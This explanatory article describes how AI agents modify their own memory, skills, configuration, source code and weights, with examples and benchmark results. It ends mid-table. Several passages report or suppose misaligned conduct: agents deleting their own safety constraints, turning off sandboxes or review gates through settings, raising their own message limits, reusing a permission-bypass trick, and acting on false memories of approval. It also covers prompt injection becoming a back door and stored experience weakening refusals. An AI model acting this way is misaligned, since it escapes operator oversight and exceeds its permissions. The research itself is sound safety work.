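# Degrees of self-modification in AI agents: memory, skills, configuration and source code

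## What an AI agent is made of and what it can change

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it act over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and uses the results in later steps. Many agents can also change themselves, and these changes can affect very different parts of the agent.

Hermes Agent, a personal agent from the AI company Nous Research, keeps a small text file about its user. If the user says they prefer short answers, the agent can add a line about this to the file. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the line becomes part of the agent's instructions from the next session on. Adding the line does not change the program that runs the agent.

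Ouroboros is an agent that may edit the folder containing its own program. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running copy that sometimes sent the same message twice. After people in its public channels noticed, the agent traced the fault to its own code and wrote a guard against duplicates. Once the change had passed review, the altered program handled later conversations.

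Both agents modified themselves. Changes to skills and settings fall between the saved note and the rewritten program, and the model itself can also change.

### The parts of an agent

In their survey of the research, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

Here θ stands for the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Σ stands for everything around the model that makes it an agent. Ren and colleagues call this the scaffold; the more common word among engineers is now harness. They split it further:

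Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t)

The harness consists of the prompts, the memory (with the rules for storing and retrieving it), the tools, and the remaining control logic, such as scheduling and safety constraints. The model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent retains between calls must be stored in the harness, unless someone has trained it into the weights.

In a deployed agent, most of these symbols are files. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, is a useful example because its developers document it in detail. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists the text files in the agent's working folder. MEMORY.md holds long-term memory, USER.md holds facts about the user, and SOUL.md sets out the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. SOUL.md is an example of a self-description file, a text that the harness loads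 in every session and that states the agent's character, aims and standing rules. Skills have their own folders. A skill is a reusable procedure, such as the steps for deploying a website, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. A separate configuration file specifies which model to call, which tools to enable and which permissions to grant. The source code of the harness underlies all of these files.

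An agent can therefore change at five levels: memory (including self-description files), skills, configuration, source code and model. Other authors divide the list differently. Ren and colleagues, for instance, have no separate symbol for settings, which is understandable because one settings file can affect the tools, the control logic and even the choice of model.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw the message "Deploy the staging site". OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the sequence that follows.

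The message first reaches the gateway, the long-running process at the centre of the harness. The gateway checks the request, finds the session it belongs to and queues the request so that two runs never work on the same session at once. It then looks up the settings for this run, including which model to call and how long each attempt may last (48 hours by default). These settings are part of the configuration, which the harness uses again later to decide which tools the agent may use.

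Next the harness assembles the context, all the text the model will see. For skills, it includes only a list. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, each entry has a name, a description and a file path, and the model opens the full instructions only if it needs them. The harness includes the memory and self-description files in full, up to default caps that OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives as 12,000 characters for one file and 60,000 for all of them together. It cuts anything over these limits from the context but leaves the files on disk intact, so the model may not see a line near the end of a long memory file unless it looks for it. On ordinary turns, daily notes stay out of the context until the model searches for them.

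The harness then calls the model, the only step that uses the weights. The model returns either a reply or a request for a tool. It cannot run anything itself, so the harness checks the request against the tool's declared format, runs the tool if policy allows, and passes the result back. The model then returns a reply or requests another tool. In the example, it would probably request to read the deployment skill first and then to run the commands in it. Once the model returns a reply, the harness sends it and stores the exchange in a database.

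An agent changes its own harness by calling tools, whether to save a memory or to edit a setting or source file. If the model writes "I've added that to my memory" without calling the memory tool, nothing has been saved. Nous Research warns that small local models, roughly those under 30 billion parameters, often do this.

### When a change takes effect

An altered file does nothing until the harness reads it again, and harnesses read different files at different moments.

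A change to an agent's memory may not take effect until long after it is saved. Hermes Agent reads its memory files once, when a session starts, and keeps that copy fixed until the session ends. It saves a new note to disk immediately, but the note enters the instructions only in the next session. This reduces cost because the model's earlier processing of the start of a prompt can be reused if that text never changes. On a chat app, a session can survive reboots and run for weeks, and the note stays out of the instructions until the user starts a new one. The same rule applies to a self-description file edited mid-session, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. The timing is less clear for OpenClaw. According to one page of its documentation, the harness inserts these files on the first turn of a new session; according to another, it inserts them on every turn. If the second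 is right, an edited memory takes effect from the user's next message.

Changes to skills take effect sooner. In OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, which manages skills the agent writes for itself, an updated skill list applies from the next turn, but the agent can read a skill's new text during the current turn if it reopens the file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, monitors the skill folders, so an edited instruction takes effect within the running session.

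According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, most changes to settings apply while the gateway is running, including changes to the model, the available tools and the approval policy. A few, such as changes to the network port and the authentication mode, need a restart, which the gateway performs automatically by default. How quickly a change takes effect is a poor guide to how much it matters, since a new approval policy can govern the agent's next operation, while a note about the user's taste in prose waits for a new session.

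A change to source code ordinarily takes effect only after a restart, because the running process keeps executing the code it loaded. In *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware*, the blogger lispmeister has the agent rebuild the program and then restart the gateway. Something must start the agent after it has rewritten itself, possibly badly. Razzhigaev and colleagues use a launcher for this, a separate program outside the folder that the agent edits.

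Switching to another model is a change of setting and takes effect when other such changes do. Producing new weights requires training, which Ren and colleagues describe as slower and costlier than changing the harness.

### What counts as self-modification

Self-modification is a lasting change to the agent, begun or made by the agent, that affects its later behaviour. Ren and colleagues formalise a close relative, self-improvement, as an update rule:

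A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, E(π_t; Σ_t, C_t))

In the rule, π_t is the agent's current way of acting, and C_t is the situation it acts in, such as a stream of tasks or a conversation. E runs the agent in that situation and produces a signal, such as a record of what happened, a critique or a proposed edit. U then makes a lasting change to the weights or the harness, taking into account the agent's current and earlier versions. The paper's term "improvement" describes the aim. "Self-modification" is broader because it includes changes that don't improve the agent, such as saving a false note about the user, which alters later behaviour as a true one does.

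Adapting within a conversation is not self-modification. If a user gives her name halfway through a chat, Hermes Agent can use it for the rest of that chat even if it saves nothing, because the name is in the context. Ren and colleagues treat this as temporary execution state, which the agent typically discards when the task is over. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because a session that runs for weeks retains a lot of information, and Hermes Agent can also search the text of old conversations, which the harness stores automatically. This archive is perhaps best seen as raw material, since it affects behaviour only when the agent retrieves something from it.

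Writing code for a user differs from self-modification because the code goes into a different program, although the agent may use the same tools and programming skill. Razzhigaev and colleagues keep the two apart by having Ouroboros work in a separate folder when it works for someone else. It returns a patch or a finished product and leaves its own program unchanged. A script written for a user can still become part of the agent if the agent saves it as a skill. Saving the script is what modifies the agent, and running it later makes no further change to the agent.

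A developer's update to the product is also not self-modification. In *v2026.8.1* (2026), OpenClaw's developers made automatic skill-learning the default on new installations. Agents installed after that behave differently from earlier ones, but no agent had any part in the change. OpenClaw's agent can also install an update itself, though its instructions permit this only when the user explicitly asks. This is a mixed case, because the agent runs the installer but only at the user's request, and the developers wrote the update. In Ouroboros's duplicate-message repair, by contrast, people pointed out the fault, but the agent chose to act on it and wrote the fix, so the repair counts as self-modification.

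### Applying a change and proposing one

In the formula above, producing an edit (E) and committing it (U) are separate operations that different parties can carry out. An agent applies a change when the change takes effect without anyone else's consent. It proposes a change when it prepares the edit and leaves the decision to a person or another agent. A review gate is the check that a proposal must pass.

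A single setting often determines whether an agent applies a change or only proposes it, and the same agent can apply changes to one folder while proposing them for another. By default, Hermes Agent adds new memories without asking. With the setting write_approval switched on, it asks the user first, or queues the note if it cannot ask right away. Edits and deletions from its automatic background review are queued even with the setting off. OpenClaw has a similar switch for learned skills. In "auto" mode the background review saves skills directly, and in "propose" mode it writes drafts that don't load until someone accepts them. OpenClaw's default has moved towards applying changes directly. It earlier presented a newly written skill as a pending proposal, "not a direct write into live skills". Even in automatic mode, the learning process may only suggest changes to skills that people wrote,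 according to the release notes for OpenClaw's August version.

Approval offers little protection if the proposal can change afterward, and all three projects guard against this. Hermes Agent refuses an approved edit if the target entry has changed in the meantime, and OpenClaw's August release sends a revised proposal back for another review. Ouroboros takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change before review and checks it again before saving.

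When one agent proposes a change to another agent in the same system, the system as a whole can still modify itself. Ouroboros can start helper agents that write patches in isolated copies of the code, and only the parent agent may commit them. The parent and the panel of models that reviews the result are both part of Ouroboros, so a change can go from idea to running code without a person approving it.

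### Version control in plain words

Programmers manage changes to source code with version control, software that records a project's history. Its terms come up often when agents edit their own programs. In the examples below, a hypothetical OpenClaw agent fixes a bug that makes it send messages twice.

- A *repository* is a project's folder of files together with the record of their changes. Example: the copy of OpenClaw's source code on the operator's computer.
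- A *diff* is a line-by-line listing of the differences between two versions. Example: two lines removed and five added in the file that sends messages.
- A *commit* is a saved set of changes with a short description. Example: "Stop sending duplicate messages".
- A *branch* is a separate line of commits within one repository. Example: the agent saves its repair on a branch called "fix", while the program keeps running from the branch called "main".
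- A *merge* combines two sets of changes that started from the same earlier version. Example: the operator brings "fix" into "main".
- A *fork* is a separately kept copy of a project's code that carries its own changes. Example: the operator's OpenClaw, which now contains a repair that nobody else has.
- *Upstream* is the original project that a fork came from and that goes on publishing updates. Example: the public OpenClaw repository.

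lispmeister strings these operations together into a workflow for an agent that patches itself. The agent finds a bug, reads the relevant source files and writes a patch, which is a diff in a form that a tool can apply. It commits the patch to a branch other than main and notifies the operator. The operator reviews the change and merges it, and only then does the agent rebuild and restart. In a more cautious variant a second agent, with its own workspace, does all the programming, so that the agent which reads the user's messages never edits the code. The post is a design sketch on a personal blog and reports no trial of either version. Its reason for keeping the merge in human hands is a concrete one, though: if the agent can both edit its source and trigger a rebuild, then a malicious instruction hidden in an email it happens to be processing could end up as a permanent back door in the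 program.

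## How degrees of self-modification are told apart

Several papers from 2026 rank the changes an agent can make to itself from shallow to deep, but they don't agree on what makes a change deep. Some go by which part of the agent changes, and others by how long the change lasts or how risky it seems. An older classification sorts changes by how they affect the agent's abilities.

### Sorting by the part that changes

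The simplest division, used by Ren and colleagues, is between model and harness. Besides the difference in speed, they note that harness changes are typically easier to undo, while a lesson stored in the weights is more stable and carries over to many tasks. They expect harness changes to alter behaviour substantially too, so the division doesn't rank changes by importance. They also distinguish two roles for the agent. It can supply raw material, such as transcripts or ratings of its own answers, which a separate training procedure turns into new weights, or it can edit its prompts, tools and control logic directly.

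Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, divide the harness in two and write the agent as

A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t)

θ again stands for the weights. S stands for assets, meaning memory, skills, tools and the other information the model can draw on. H stands for architecture: the control program, the order of the stages in a task, and the division of work among several agents. Settings that govern how a task runs also belong to architecture.

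The three parts are ordered from shallowest to deepest: assets, architecture and model. An asset can usually be edited or replaced on its own. A change to the architecture affects how the agent uses all its assets, and a change to the model's weights affects the learned decisions underneath. According to the paper, a lesson stored at a deeper level can influence more decisions but is harder to trace or reverse. In one example, an agent checks its work only after a resource-intensive rewrite. Moving the check before the rewrite gives the agent no new ability, but it changes which assumptions reach the rewrite. Of the 108 methods in the paper's catalogue, 51 mainly change assets, 43 the architecture and 14 the model. These counts show what researchers have worked on but don't measure which kind of change works best.

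Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reverse the last two. Their layers run from prompts through memory and skills to weights, and then to the harness code, which they treat as the most fundamental. Neither paper measures depth, so the disagreement is probably about what "depth" means. Zhou, Hu and colleagues have in mind the learned decisions that underlie everything the agent does. Zhang and colleagues are interested in systems that rewrite their own instructions for improving, which in current agents are mostly in code.

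A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) rates six mechanisms of self-modification by persistence and risk. Choosing or combining existing skills lasts only for a session and is low-risk. Writing a new skill is persistent and medium-risk, while an agent's edits to its own system prompt are persistent and high-risk. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and changes to the agent's own graph, which sets the order of its steps, are both permanent and very high-risk. The table has no row for a saved note, a changed setting or a patch to the harness.

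Roitman gives no measurements to support the ratings, and the persistence column seems to depend partly on the operator's habits. He recommends keeping skills under version control so that anyone can restore an earlier state. Version control would also work for a graph stored as files, and a change to the graph would then be no more permanent than a new skill.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposal without an implementation, uses a similar ranking. It rates changes to memory as low to moderate risk, changes to skills as moderate and changes to weights as high. Its highest level is any change to the mechanism that produces later improvements, wherever that mechanism is. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) orders changes by their permanence and the computing power they require, and *Layered Mutability* (2026) orders them by how well an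 observer can see them.

### One fault, four repairs

In an invented example, an assistant runs on a computer set to Berlin time, and its user lives in Lisbon, where it is always an hour earlier. When she asks for a meeting at 3 pm, the assistant passes "15:00" to its calendar tool, which interprets it as Berlin time, so the meeting is scheduled for 2 pm in Lisbon. After her third complaint, the assistant decides to fix the problem, which it could do at any of four levels.

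| Repair | Tasks affected | What a reviewer sees | What it survives | What a later update can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: a note, "The user is in Lisbon; book in Lisbon time" | Any task where the note is in the context and the model follows it | One plain sentence | A restart, but not the loss of the memory file | Usually nothing, though a new model may follow the note less reliably |
| Configuration: the time zone changes from Berlin to Lisbon | Everything that reads the setting, including scheduled jobs and log times | One changed value | A restart and a lost memory, but not a reset of the settings | Rename the setting, so that the harness ignores the old line |
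| Skill: steps and a short script that add an hour before booking | Bookings for which the model opens the skill | A page of instructions and some code | A restart, and a lost memory unless the script looks up her city there | Leave the skill in place but make it wrong |
| Source code: the calendar tool reads times as Lisbon time | Every event that passes through that code | A diff of a few lines, perhaps with tests | A restart (which it needs to take effect) and a lost memory | Overwrite the patch, or conflict with it in a fork |

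The note is the easiest to read, but its effect is the hardest to predict because a reviewer can't tell how often the model will act on it. *Layered Mutability* raises this difficulty about stored memories in general. The changed setting will certainly take effect wherever the harness uses the value, but the one-line change doesn't show where that is. For example, a report that used to arrive at 8 am in Berlin may now arrive at 9.

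The skill could also fail because the developers fix the bug. Suppose they release a version in which the calendar tool reads times in the user's own zone. The skill still turns 15:00 into 16:00, so the meeting is now scheduled an hour late, even though the skill was correct when the agent wrote it and nobody has changed it since.

Unlike the note and the skill, the patch works even if the model does no reasoning about time zones. But it also affects users the agent didn't account for. If a colleague in Berlin shares the assistant, her 3 pm meetings are now booked for 4 pm.

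### Sorting by effect

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, proposed a classification in 2015 that ignores the part and looks at the result. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, there are three kinds of change:

- *Self-modification*, in his narrower sense, alters the system's code without necessarily improving anything. A polymorphic virus, which rewrites its own code as it spreads, does this.
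- *Weak recursive self-improvement* makes a system better at its tasks within a fixed method, and the returns eventually diminish. An example is a program that searches for better neural-network designs by a search procedure that stays the same.
- *Strong recursive self-improvement* makes a system better at improving itself, so that each round may help the next.

A change to source code can be any of the three kinds. If the assistant renames some variables in the calendar tool, it has changed its code without improving anything. The time-zone patch makes it better at booking. If it rewrites its error-checking routine to compare every booking with the original request, it may find and fix other bugs that nobody has reported. That last change would be a candidate for the strong kind, although one improvement in finding bugs falls far short of an unbounded feedback loop. Zhang and colleagues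 place nearly all current agents in the weak category and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

To tell change from improvement, one needs to measure them separately. Zhou, Hu and colleagues define the change an update makes to the agent's choices as

δ_t(x) = d_TV(π_{A_{t+1}}(· | x), π_{A_t}(· | x))

Here x is a situation in which the agent must act, and π gives the probability of each possible action before and after the update. The total variation distance d_TV is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when the two versions never choose the same action. If the assistant corrected the hour in one booking out of ten before it saved the note and corrects it in eight out of ten afterwards, δ is 0.7.

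The expected gain is a different quantity:

ΔJ_t = E_{q∼D}[s(A_{t+1}, q; B) − s(A_t, q; B)]

The gain is the average difference in score s between the new and old versions, over tasks q from a collection D, with the same computing budget B for both. An update with a large δ can have a gain of zero or less, which would put it in Yampolskiy's first category.

After the calendar patch, the model still passes "15:00" to the tool. If we count tool calls as the actions, which the paper allows, δ is zero for that booking even though the meeting moves by an hour. ΔJ is nonzero, but its sign depends on D, because the patch improves results on a collection of the Lisbon user's requests and worsens them on a collection of her Berlin colleague's.

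The effect of a self-modification becomes clear only after someone tests it, so sorting by effect is less practical for a reviewer who has to decide from a diff before testing. The reviewer can see immediately which part of the agent would change, which may be why newer classifications rely heavily on the part changed.

### Is source code the deepest level?

A good argument for saying yes is that memory, skills and settings do nothing until code reads them. The harness code determines whether the Lisbon note enters the context, which skills are listed and what the time-zone setting controls. An agent that can edit this code can make any of the other three repairs ineffective without editing them.

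The same code may contain the logging and approval steps. Ren and colleagues group safety constraints with routing and scheduling in the control logic, so an agent with access to one may well have access to the others. If it removes the line that records its actions, its later actions won't appear in that log. Roitman describes early experiments in which agents that could rewrite their own code deleted their safety constraints to run faster. He reports this second-hand and doesn't say how many agents did it or under what conditions, so his account illustrates how this could happen but not how often it does.

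However, the argument is about what the code *can* contain. Ouroboros keeps its launcher outside the folder the agent may edit, and an operator could do the same with the log. Much of the code an agent can edit may also be trivial. Correcting a spelling mistake in an error message changes source code, but it is a shallower change than the time-zone note by almost any standard. Zhou, Hu and colleagues make the related point about architecture that the scope of a change is more informative than the size of the edit.

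Settings are a stronger counterexample. Many agents run commands in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. If the harness reads the sandbox mode from a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent can turn the sandbox off by changing one word, without changing any source code. OpenClaw's approval policy is also a setting.

*MISR* (2024), a set of tests for frontier models, includes a task built around this kind of access. The agent must solve a series of problems that takes more messages than it is allowed to send. A configuration file sets the limit, and the agent can open that file from the command line. It has to raise the limit to finish the task. The limit is a mild restriction, and the designers intended the agent to find the file, but an agent that finishes the task has still loosened a control on itself without changing any source code.

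A text skill is only a set of instructions, but it can lead to source code changes if the agent has a shell, a command line that can run almost any program. If the instructions are to open the calendar code, replace four lines and restart the gateway, following them has the same result as patching the code directly. A skill's possible effects therefore depend on the tools and permissions the agent has when it follows the skill.

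Roitman worries about a milder case, in which a customer-service agent writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. He suggests that agents should write skills using only tools they are already approved to use. This restriction is sensible when the tools are narrow, such as one that looks up an order, but it does very little when one of them is an unrestricted shell.

The usual ranking, in which source code reaches further than memory, skills and configuration, holds if the agent can't write to the settings that govern its controls and its skills can't run arbitrary commands. Without those protections, a reviewer can't learn much from the ranking.

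### Task behaviour, update procedure and controls

These counterexamples suggest asking what each change affects, as well as which file it is in. A change may affect how the agent does its tasks, how it makes later changes, or the controls on the agent.

*Task behaviour* is what the agent does for its user, such as booking a meeting at the right hour. The *update procedure* is the way the agent produces and accepts changes to itself. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, break one round of it into three functions, which in slightly simplified notation give

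A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))

P produces a candidate change, F gathers evidence about it, for instance by running tests, and R selects what to keep. Which part of the agent changes is one of nine dimensions in the paper's classification. The others include who writes the change, what triggers it, where the feedback comes from and what the system requires before accepting it. Two agents that edit their own code can differ on all of these. The code they edit may carry out tasks or be the update procedure itself.

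*Controls* are the permissions, sandboxes, approval steps, spending caps and logs that limit or record what the agent does. They overlap with the update procedure because a review gate both determines which changes are kept and protects the operator from bad ones. An agent that weakens its review gate therefore affects both its controls and its update procedure.

Each level can hold all three kinds of change, as more invented examples from the calendar assistant show.

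| Level | Task behaviour | Update procedure | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Book in Lisbon time" | "After a failed booking, write a new skill" | "The user has approved all future bookings" (false) |
| Skill | Convert the time before booking | Steps for drafting and testing other skills | Steps for getting round a refused permission |
| Configuration | Time zone | Save learned skills without review | Turn the sandbox off |
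| Source code | The calendar tool | The routine that decides which edits to keep | The line that writes to the log |

The two skills in the first two columns could be stored in the same folder and format. Ren and colleagues call the first an object-level skill, because it acts on the task, and the second a meta-level skill, because it acts on the agent's own configuration. They treat the meta-level skill as the central case for self-improvement because the agent can later improve that skill too. An operator who lets the agent save skills freely, believing they are a shallow form of self-modification, would permit both kinds.

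The false note in the controls column, which claims that the user has already agreed to a booking, is dangerous when the harness leaves it to the model to check whether it has permission. If the harness itself asks the user before each booking, the note has no effect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions.

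Their paper comes closest to this threefold division. It groups memories, skills and tools into one domain in which changes can persist, with separate domains for the environment that enforces safety boundaries, the feedback that selects changes, and the procedures that produce them. It also distinguishes how long a change lasts, how much of itself the system may modify, and how much of the process runs without outside intervention. One of these can increase without the others, so an agent might keep thousands of notes for years without ever changing how it writes them.

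Gong and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the level of self-modification is a poor guide. Two coding agents find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One uses it once and saves nothing. The other completes its task, receives a high score, saves the trick as a general repair skill and reuses it in later work. A model trained on records of that work might learn the trick too. A reviewer who looks only at the level would see a new skill for repairing code and might reasonably call it a modest change. Deleting the skill would help, but if the evaluator still rewards finished tasks and ignores permission violations, the next such shortcut will score well too.

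## Memory and self-description files

An agent with a memory can use what it learned days earlier. Whether it does depends on several steps, from what it saves to how the model interprets the saved text.

One task in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The table and column names are obscure. For example, electronics reviews are in g2_reviews, and the column vrf marks verified purchases. Electronics prices are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars. An agent that saves these facts doesn't have to rediscover them for each question.

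### The memory cycle

Agents differ in what triggers a write to memory. In Hermes Agent, the model calls a memory tool when it judges something worth keeping, but many research systems write on a schedule. Asawa and colleagues tested three of these. With a notepad, the model updates a page of notes at every turn. Mem0, an add-on memory system, extracts memories at each step, and ACE revises a "playbook" of lessons after each completed problem.

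Memory systems also differ in what they store. Among those examined in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), AgentNet keeps records of whole attempts, both successes and failures, while SE-Agent condenses its attempts into general strategies. For the review database, a full record would contain every query and its result, and a condensed one might be "Electronics prices are in cents". The condensed version takes fewer tokens to reload and is easier to apply to a new question, but it omits the evidence, so a later reader can't tell whether the agent checked the claim repeatedly or guessed.

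Memory grows, and at some point the system has to shorten it or leave things out. The simplest approach is to keep the whole history in the prompt until the model's context is full. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex automatically compress long conversations. With a notepad, the model itself chooses what to keep whenever it rewrites its notes.

Retrieval then selects entries for the task at hand. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the memory as a set of entries M = {E_1, …, E_n}. For a new task x, the system picks a relevant subset M(x) and places it beside the task in the prompt:

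y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here y is the agent's output, and the weights θ do not change. Entries outside M(x) have no effect on y. M(x) is usually a small subset. Zhao and colleagues retrieved three entries at each step, and Asawa and colleagues set Mem0 to retrieve ten.

### A retrieval rule with numbers

A well-known rule for choosing the subset comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a small town of characters run by a language model. Each memory receives a score:

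score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it saves the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The system rescales each score so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three.

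Suppose the calendar assistant from the earlier example used this rule. Its user has gone to New York for the autumn and asks for a call at 3 pm. The input values are invented.

| Note | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is in Lisbon; book in Lisbon time" | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.00 |
| "The user is in New York until December" | 48 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 + 1 + 0.83 = 2.50 |
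| "The user prefers short answers" | 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

For the second note, recency is 0.995^48, or about 0.79, which becomes 0.67 after rescaling. The outdated Lisbon note scores higher because it is worded more like a booking request and because the assistant has been using it daily, so the rule treats it as fresh even though the New York note is newer. If the prompt has room for only one note, the call will be five hours off. With room for two, the prompt includes both, and the model has to work out which is still correct.

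### Files the harness loads every time

A self-description file is included in the prompt for every task, without first being selected as relevant. A line in OpenClaw's SOUL.md such as "Ask before spending money" therefore acts as a standing instruction. By contrast, a memory usually records something about the world, such as where the user lives.

The boundary is not strict, since OpenClaw and Hermes Agent also load their main memory files every time. If an agent saves "Always book without asking" in one of those files, the line also works as a standing instruction.

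Ouroboros has two self-description files, and its harness protects them differently. One is a constitution, a list of numbered principles that the harness re-reads from disk on every pass through a task and never shortens. The agent's ordinary tools can't write to it. The other is an identity profile, which the agent may rewrite but not delete. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, messages from the public can't directly trigger the tools that edit the agent's identity. This arrangement relies on the model following the constitution when the two files conflict, and loading a text into the context doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

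Because a self-description is always present, a bad line in it can affect what the agent remembers. An agent told to "finish every task without asking questions" will probably save lessons about how it did so. Restoring the old self-description leaves those lessons in memory.

### What memory gains

To find out how much an agent learns from experience, one has to separate learning from ability. A strong model may do well on every question in a series without remembering any of them. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated history and once with a fresh start each time. The gain on problem t is the difference in reward:

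g_t = r_t(with history) − r_t(fresh start)

In the database task, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 minus the fraction of the 15 permitted exploratory queries that the agent used. An agent that needs three queries from a fresh start and one with its notes raises its reward from 0.80 to 0.93, a gain of 0.13. The benchmark divides the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, averaged 0.551 on this task with its history and 0.205 without it, a gain of 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or 43.6%.

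The benchmark, CL-Bench for short, has 301 problems across six such tasks. The tasks include forecasting furniture sales, fixing bugs in two code projects and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* covers a different, similarly named benchmark that tests whether a model can learn from new material in its prompt.

The simplest system in the paper, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, performed best, with a gain of 25.4% compared with 23.9% for Claude Code. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true of most of their comparisons. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0's gain of 20.2% was practically the same as plain history's 20.1%. ACE cost more than three times as much as either and gained 8.6%.

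Razzhigaev and colleagues later ran Ouroboros on the same tasks, also with Sonnet 4.6. They prevented it from changing its source code and cleared the conversation between questions, so it could carry lessons to later questions only through its memory. Ouroboros scored 0.2301, compared with 0.1960 for carrying the history in the prompt and 0.1855 for Claude Code, both with the same model.

Ouroboros's lead is uncertain. Its score of 0.2301 is the developers' own figure, and it isn't among the 12 systems on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. The two comparison scores match that leaderboard, but the benchmark paper reports 22.3%, plus or minus 4.1 points, for the plain-history system, where the leaderboard reports 0.196. Both report identical totals for one of the tasks, monitoring radio signals, so the difference probably comes from how they scale and average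 the scores. If Ouroboros's score is on the paper's scale, its lead is well within the margin of error.

These scores are also rewards, and a reward includes whatever the system could do without any memory. Reward and gain can differ widely. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a reward of 3.5% but a gain of 18.2%. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't give a gain for Ouroboros. Their result still suggests that saved notes can do about as well as a complete history, which would be useful for an agent that runs for months and can't keep everything in its prompt.

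### Where the cycle fails

Ouroboros's memory helped on several tasks but failed when the database changed. Halfway through the 40 questions, the benchmark adds a new column with updated prices for electronics and leaves the old price column in place. A note naming the old column is then out of date, but a query based on it still runs without an error and returns a plausible but wrong number.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that retrieval returned lessons from the wrong domain, and that the agent sometimes wrote a useful lesson only after failing the attempt where it would have helped. They suggest recording each lesson's domain and when the agent learned it. This might help with stale and misplaced lessons, but it wouldn't make the agent write them sooner.

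An agent can fail to use a note even when the note is correct and in the right place. In one CL-Bench task, the agent estimates survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies that each measure different variables. By the fifteenth study, its notes covered variables that the current study lacked. It dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted the same estimates for all of them.

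An agent can also draw too strong a conclusion from a single result. In the sales task, one agent thought it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of roughly 16% a year, reaching 580.

Such errors can make an agent perform worse with memory than without it. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the unit of profit) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, and about 115 when it had a notepad.

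### Harmless experience and weaker refusals

Memory can also change which requests an agent will carry out. Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven models store experience only from ordinary, harmless tasks, such as navigating websites and doing simulated household chores. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of cases in which an agent acted unsafely.

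The rate rose for every model on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the household test, it rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those agents used a fixed memory. When the agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, most of the increase came early, and the rate didn't return to its starting level for any model.

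Longer prompts might distract models from their safety training, so Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was originally 37%. It was 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with experience from the growing memory, so the content of the experience was responsible for nearly all of the increase.

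Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the content of successful experience, which describes how to get things done and contains few examples of declining. They read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour and found that most involved either general procedures or steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. In a minority, the memory had mostly taught the agent to format its output correctly, and the agent had previously been safe partly because it was failing. This was the main cause in 39% of Claude's cases on the household test, so some of the measured decline in safety reflects a gain in competence.

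Saving examples of refusals kept the attack success rate down, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer of their ordinary tasks.

### Four ways for an agent to go wrong

Shao and colleagues looked for similar effects in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out its steps). They call the problem "misevolution". In the table, the attack success rate is the share of requests for harmful code that the agent fulfilled.

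| Part | What changed | Result | Effect of a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained on tasks they had set themselves | Safety scores fell for every model tested | Further safety training raised one model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%; attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6% | Telling the agent that memories are "for reference only": 66.9% and 13.1% |
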